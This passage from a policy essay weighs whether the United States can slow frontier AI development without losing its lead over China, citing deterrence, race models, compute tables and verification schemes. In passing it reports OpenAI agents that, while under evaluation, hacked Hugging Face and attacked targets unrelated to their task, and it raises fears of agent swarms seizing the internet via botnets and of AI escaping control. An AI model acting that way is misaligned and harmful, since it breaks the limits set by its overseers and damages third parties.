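MAIM also requires both governments to believe in it. A leader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will not expect anyone to bomb a data centre over it, and may cross the threshold for an attack without noticing. Deterrence could even produce more dangerous AI if each government trained its systems to watch and resist a powerful enemy.

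These are good reasons not to rely on MAIM, but it should be compared with a race, which could also end in sabotage and missile strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim to know which of the two carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. They prefer agreements with inspections, which would slow both sides without either having to threaten an attack.

### How racing might make AI safer

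In the 2013 model, the leader's safety level rises with its lead, which supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a long lead leaves time for safety. A country that slowed down early might have no lead left when safety work mattered most.

For a lead to reduce the risk, the leader has to notice the danger and choose to stop. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has shown little concern about alignment. The lead must also last. If a rival that hates to lose responds by taking more risks, as in Stafford's model, the leader's extra months of testing do not protect anyone from the rival's AI. The argument is strongest where the leader can get further ahead without alarming its rival, for example by protecting its models from theft.

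Racing could also make the more careful developer more likely to win. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it finishes first, and a careless one has a 30% chance. If each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is 20%. Now suppose the careful developer hurries, which raises its chance of winning to 80% and its own risk to 15%. The overall risk falls to 18%. But if the careless developer hurries in response, and its risk rises to 45% while its chance of winning stays the same, the overall risk is 21%, slightly higher than if neither had hurried.

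So this argument holds only if one country is much more careful than the other and the rival does not react much. There is some evidence of a difference in care, such as Kimi K3's weaker safeguards against hacking requests. However, Beijing also wants AI to be controllable, and the US defence secretary wants speed even if alignment suffers somewhat. A country's record with chatbots also may not show how it would handle superintelligence.

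Safety researchers have a reason to want better models. Lessons from a weak system may not apply to a much stronger one, and stronger systems can do some of the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher as capable as a person and have it work on aligning its successors. Google DeepMind also hopes that future AI will help people supervise AI. If alignment can advance only as fast as the models do, slowing down would do little to make AI safer.

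This is a good argument for studying frontier models, but a weaker one for moving quickly to the next ones. Researchers would learn most if developers stayed at a new level of capability for a while after reaching it, which a developer in a race cannot do without losing ground. AI researchers would speed up safety work only if developers assigned them to it.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in "Racing toward clarity" that accelerating AGI development could make relations between states more stable. Her essay appears in the same 2025 collection as Fearon's. Two governments sometimes go to war because each expects to win, and uncertain forecasts about AI make that mistake more likely. If everyone could see how AGI affected military power, a weaker state would have less reason to test a stronger one, and neither would need to prepare for the worst case it could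 imagine.

Emery-Xu and colleagues support part of this, finding that rivals compete less when they discover that they are far apart. But rivals who discover that they are close cut more corners, and the United States and China may be close. Countries can also learn where they stand without speeding up, since satellite photographs, not new missiles, ended the missile gap scare. If AI is improving quickly, an accurate picture of the balance may be out of date within months.

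### Rivalry between companies and rivalry between states

A race between companies creates only some of these dangers. Companies will not bomb each other's data centres, and they have no nuclear weapons to put on alert. But more companies than countries are competing, and the gaps between them are much smaller than the gap between the United States and China.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually mean more danger. If the teams know one another's capabilities and both enmity and μ are 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Five is also the number of American companies that do most of the frontier work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 study by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with a similar result, in which splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed.

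This weakens the claim that America's lead gives it time to work on safety. In the model, a developer's lead is its distance from the nearest rival of any nationality. American AI models may be seven months ahead of Chinese ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic released their latest flagships only eight days apart. Neither company can use the seven months for safety work alone, because the other would overtake it long before any Chinese developer did. To use the national lead, the companies would have to slow down together, or the government would have to make them.

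AI companies' conduct gives mixed evidence about what they do on their own. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded the team the following year and reportedly never kept the promise. Research that would be useful only in the future was easy to cut while competitors were releasing products.

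Anthropic, by contrast, limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, so competition does not force a company to sell every model as soon as it can. Anthropic gave up sales, but its own staff could still use Mythos in their research, which makes withholding a model from sale easier than holding back development of the next one.

Governments can usually stop companies from competing at the expense of safety by making them all follow the same rules. Rendall and colleagues point out that this is much harder between countries, which have no government above them. The rivalry with China also hinders regulation at home, because the Trump administration cites the danger of losing ground as a reason not to regulate. American companies are much closer to one another than to their Chinese competitors, so a law that bound all five could relieve most of the immediate pressure on each of them, even if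 China did nothing.

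## Whether the United States could slow down without losing its lead

A law or an agreement could make all the American developers slow down together, but it would not bind their Chinese competitors. Whether the United States would stay ahead depends on how much of its seven-month lead a slowdown would use up, and on whether Chinese developers would slow down too.

### Amodei's limit and Sacks's warning

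In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities to gain time for safety work. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

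Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

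In a passage that Zilan Qian of GovAI quotes, Amodei says the democracies can slow down on their own only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects that did not slow down would otherwise pull ahead. If American developers worked at half speed and Chinese ones at full speed, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. At three-quarters speed, it would last 28. Either way, American developers would be delayed by seven months in total, which is less than the year or two Amodei wants. By his rule, they could not slow down that much unless their lead grew or China slowed down as well.

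David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, is usually cited for the opposite view. According to 80,000 Hours, he said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) dates the warning to 8 June, three months before Amodei's essay, so Sacks was not replying to Amodei. He was arguing against heavy regulation, including an "FDA for AI", which would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

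Sacks replied in September by asking why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. That is a fair question for Anthropic, which could train its next model more slowly without asking anyone. But a company that slows down alone falls behind its American rivals, and competitors who agree to limit their output may break competition law. Sacks's two positions are also hard to reconcile, since a voluntary slowdown would delay companies by as many months as a compulsory one.

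Amodei and Sacks both assume that China would continue at full speed. They disagree about whether the United States should give up any of its lead to improve safety.

### The cost of using less computing power

ChinaTalk distinguishes between two policies that people often conflate. A government could restrict what developers work with, such as their compute or their use of AI to automate research. Or it could let them build as fast as they like but require longer testing before they release new models. ChinaTalk expects restrictions to shrink the American lead substantially but not eliminate it, and expects release delays to leave the real lead about the same. It concludes that the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China.

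Under the rule of 3.25 months for every doubling of compute, which is based on the Institute for Progress estimate, each halving of American compute would shorten the American lead by roughly 3.25 months. This assumes that the lead grows logarithmically with compute.

| Compute that American developers keep | Ratio to Chinese compute | Months of lead lost | Left of a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
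| All | 16 to 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Three-quarters | 12 to 1 | 1.35 | 5.65 |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| An eighth | 2 to 1 | 9.75 | China leads by 2.75 |

On these figures, American developers could give up more than three-quarters of their compute before losing the lead, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last.

The table describes a single cut, after which American compute grows as fast as before. A freeze would shorten the lead much more. If American compute stopped growing while Chinese compute doubled every year, the United States would lose 3.25 months of lead each year and would have none left after a little over two years. Developers also need chips to serve their customers. If a developer used half of its chips for that and kept them all in that use, a 50% cut would leave none for training or research.

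By the same rule, doubling China's compute would shorten the US lead by 3.25 months, exactly as much as halving US compute. This is awkward for Sacks, who worked to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was in the White House. 80,000 Hours adds that The New York Times found he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies at the time, though Sacks says ethics officials approved his position. His investments don't make his argument wrong, but anyone who counts the months lost to regulation should include those lost to chip sales.

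Many proposed safety rules would cause almost no delay by comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists typical demands: that large companies publish their safety policies, not retaliate against whistleblowers, test whether their models can help with mass-casualty attacks, and tell the government about any that can. It estimates the effect on the race at perhaps 1% or 2%. By the rule above, a company that spent 2% of its compute on such work would be delayed by about three days.

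### Why Chinese developers might slow down too

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. If American companies innovated less, Chinese companies would have less to follow. *America First*, a Substack essay, similarly argues that developers racing to keep up will not necessarily take the lead when the leader slows down, though its author calls this speculation.

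In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, an Asia Society fellow, calls the belief that China would keep racing and win if the United States slowed down "complete BS".

To illustrate how much following American developers could help Chinese ones, a simple model assumes that Chinese developers can advance at half the normal American pace by themselves, and that following adds more speed the further behind they are. At a gap of seven months, following adds the other half of the American pace, so the gap stays the same. The table shows where the gap would settle if American developers slowed down permanently. Gaps are measured in months of progress at the normal American pace.

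| American pace | Where the gap settles | Time to gain Amodei's extra year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 months | Never |
| 75% | 3.5 months | 4 years |
| 60% | 1.4 months | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 0 | 2 years |

If American developers slowed to 75% of full speed, their lead would shrink until Chinese developers had so little left to copy that they also slowed to 75%. The United States would get its extra year and stay ahead. If Chinese developers didn't depend on American ones at all, the same slowdown would erase the lead in a little over two years.

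This model's result depends on how fast China could advance alone. If Chinese developers could manage 80% of the American pace by themselves, an American slowdown to 75% would eventually put them ahead. The finding that distillation closes half of the compute gap makes 50% a reasonable guess for China's independent pace, but nobody has measured it.

If American developers slowed down, a Chinese developer seven months behind would hardly slow down at first, because it would still have seven months' worth of better models to learn from. Even if American progress stopped completely, Chinese models would keep catching up for some time before their developers had to work without that help. Learning from American models therefore makes China less likely to get far ahead, but this dependence does much less to prevent a tie.

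American companies cannot take back what they have already released. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models performed much better after training on these reconstructions. Old answers from Claude could therefore stay useful for training other models for years, even with the reasoning hidden.

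### Holding models back before release

Release delays work differently because American developers keep advancing during them. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and would normally release it in March. If a new rule makes it wait another six months, Chinese developers cannot start collecting the model's answers until September, while the company's own researchers have had it since January. ChinaTalk gives an example that also uses a six-month delay. If China gains about six months by following American developers, the delay removes roughly all of that gain.

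The gap between publicly available models could mislead people under such a rule. American customers might see a Chinese model that was almost as good as anything they could buy, even though the best unreleased American models were many months ahead. Calls to drop the rule would probably grow when it was doing the least harm.

The "FDA for AI" that Sacks opposed would mainly delay releases. If ChinaTalk is right, that is one of the forms of regulation least likely to make the United States lose its lead.

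Delaying releases would do less for safety than limiting development, and ChinaTalk does not count delays as pacing. The agents that hacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was evaluating them, so a longer wait before release would not have stopped them. A company can also use an unreleased model to build the next one. Spies could steal the model during the delay, and an employee who left for a rival would still take ideas along.

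ChinaTalk expects American AI companies to lose sales in a slowdown but doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese developers. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. Over several years, though, lower American revenue would mean fewer American chips, and the United States would lose some of its lead.

### If AI does the research

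These estimates all come from a period when people did most AI research. If AI takes over that work, both the researchers and their experiments will run on compute, and halving it could delay progress by far more than 3.25 months.

A ban on automated research would be riskier still if only one country obeyed it. Suppose AI can take over research once it reaches today's American level, which China reaches in seven months. If the United States obeyed the ban and continued at its normal pace, it would be seven months ahead at that point. If automation then made Chinese progress three times faster, China would gain two months on the United States every month and catch up after three and a half months, so the American lead would be gone in less than a year.

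China would struggle to triple its speed, because it has so few chips to run automated researchers on. But it might be able to start automating research early. AI research is mostly software work, and according to ChinaTalk, programming is the skill in which Chinese developers have come closest to the American level.

Amodei treats automated research as a separate problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

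His speed limits are meant to apply when a unilateral slowdown could set the United States back the most. They would be safer for the country if China had similar limits, or if American officials could be confident that no Chinese developer was close to automating its research.

### How large a lead is enough

People in Washington told Qian that the United States needed stricter export controls and better defences against distillation, so that it would be far enough ahead to feel comfortable with pacing. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from the policies they favoured that the real answer was "the larger, the better".

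Qian doubts that any lead will ever feel sufficient, because the fear of China does not depend on how well Chinese models score. She describes a bundle of six "but China" arguments, three about AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data) and three about its outputs (commercialisation, the use of open-weight models and diffusion). Someone who accepts that Chinese models are seven months behind can always move on to another argument.

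Qian thinks many of these arguments mistake China's ambitions for achievements, or its resources for useful capabilities. She doubts, for example, that state surveillance gives China an advantage in data, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web and Chinese companies seldom share their data with one another. Raw text is also becoming less important. She cites an estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026.

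She also gives little weight to stories of famous researchers returning to China. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. Even a real brain drain would take too long to matter during a slowdown of a year or so.

Her case is strong for short slowdowns but weaker for permanent ones. She is right that China's electricity is of little use for AI without chips, but Chinese chip production could change greatly over five years.

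To slow down without losing its lead, the United States needs a lead roughly as long as the planned delay, plus a margin for errors in measuring the gap. Epoch's estimate for Kimi K3 was uncertain by about two months in either direction, so a three-month delay would need a lead of about five months, even if China did not slow down at all. The United States has about seven, so the size of the gap is not a reason to refuse a three-month delay. The lead is too short for Amodei's extra year without help from China or from the following effect.

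Those who want the widest possible lead reply that too small a lead is the worse mistake, because there may be no second chance, whereas a larger lead than necessary only wastes some effort. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. In a passage quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), he also argues that Chinese projects, if they were ahead, would run the risks American companies were trying to avoid, and could dominate democracies militarily if they survived them. Anthropic says the democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and that their main task is not to squander it. Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, thinks every month of lead matters for safety.

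This is a good argument for preventing theft and distillation, which adds to the lead without making American AI any more dangerous. It does not support every way of getting ahead. Qian notes that one way to widen the gap is to push American AI forward, including through recursive self-improvement, but this is the kind of progress that pacing is supposed to slow down.

Katzke and Futerman warn that a very large lead could also tempt China to attack before the United States got further ahead. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, shares this worry and finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei fears that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes that the same systems will obey the government that owns them.

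### What the two governments could agree to

Most people who advocate a pause want a mutual one, as Astral Codex Ten points out, and that would avoid the problem of the United States losing its lead. The American and Chinese governments made a small start with the dialogue and incident channel they agreed on around Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026. Amodei welcomed the channel in his second essay. Trump's promise of "joint guardrails" in November was much vaguer.

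An incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, though it doesn't slow anyone down. Xiao of Tsinghua University thinks the two countries distrust each other too much for a grand bargain and should begin with small steps like this. She suggests joint or parallel exercises in handling AI failures, technical exchanges on how to test models, and talks about terminology, since the two sides may use the same words for different risks.

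Sacks also sees room for a narrow deal. In May he said the two countries might agree on cybersecurity standards, because neither wants "rogue actors" to have dangerous models, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. He cited as a precedent the late 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi to keep AI away from nuclear weapons systems. Neither leader gave up much by agreeing, since neither had much reason to want AI in those systems.

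An agreement to slow down would need to limit something more specific.

| What the agreement limits | What the other side could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in large data centres | Satellite images, power use, sales records | A country can spread chips over many small sites |
| Compute used in one training run | Records from the chips, inspectors on site | A developer can split the run or disguise it as ordinary use |
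| AI that automates research | Evaluators inside the company | The work can move to a secret laboratory |
| Release of models with dangerous skills | Anyone can test a public model | Private and military use continues |

The terms of an agreement would also decide which country gained. If both countries halved their compute, the ratio would still be 16 to 1, and by the rough rule the American lead would stay the same. China would in effect be promising to remain behind. Japan accepted a smaller quota of battleships than Britain and the United States in 1922, resented it, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. *America First* notes that Chinese leaders have already spoken against "new historical injustices" in AI. A cap on the size of any single training run would suit China better, but Washington would dislike it, because American developers would reach the cap first.

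### How either side could check

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to pace AI development, and compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. They could check in detail whether a company follows the practices it claims to, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

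It would be much harder for a country to place evaluators in the other's AI companies than in its own. A bank and its supervisor answer to the same government, but a Chinese evaluator with an employee's access to Anthropic would see the training methods that Washington most wants to protect. Beijing would be just as worried about an American inside DeepSeek. Each country could use its own evaluators and share their findings, but then each would have to trust the other's reports.

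Chips are easier to inspect than software because inspectors can count them without learning how a model works. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), notes that Amodei mentions the SALT arms talks of the Cold War. The 1972 SALT agreement limited missile launchers, which satellites could see, but not the number of warheads on each missile, so the United States and the Soviet Union added warheads. A limit on chips would leave a similar gap, because developers would look for better algorithms and governments would have to keep lowering the limit to get the same effect.

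Small violations might not matter much, though. Under the rule that each doubling of compute gains 3.25 months, a country would need about 24% more compute than it declared to gain one month, and nearly four and a half times the declared amount to gain seven. A secret programme large enough to gain seven months would need many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide from satellites and suppliers. This would be less reassuring if research were automated, because a modest secret project could then advance much faster than the rule predicts.

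The US government already knows about some Chinese AI training abroad, because a November 2026 rule requires data-centre operators to find out who is using large numbers of American chips. The Chinese government has no comparable information about training in American data centres, and might ask for it before accepting any limit.

### Doubts in Beijing and Washington

Chinese officials took Amodei's essay as an attack. The commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The officials had some grounds, because Amodei asks for China's eventual cooperation but also asks Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, made this objection in the state newspaper Global Times, and Xiao pointed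 out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

The state newspaper China Daily compared the coordination between American companies to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. China Daily still supported the planned dialogue and said the two countries should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone. A Global Times commentary used Amodei's own concern against him, arguing that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI, according to TRT Haber's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*.

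In the letter to The Straits Times, a freelance policy adviser argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. Governments have negotiated with enemies they described in worse terms, such as the Soviet Union, but they usually had something to offer. The obvious concession for Washington to offer is easing export controls, but Amodei wants to keep them whatever China does.

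American sceptics fear that China would refuse to sign an agreement, or would sign one and then cheat. Amodei told CBS News that the hardest dilemma for his plan was that China and other adversaries might not slow down. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks the United States must not lose its lead, so he is unlikely to offer China limits on American compute. Sacks favours talks with China but expects them to achieve only a little, because each country still has to protect itself from the other.
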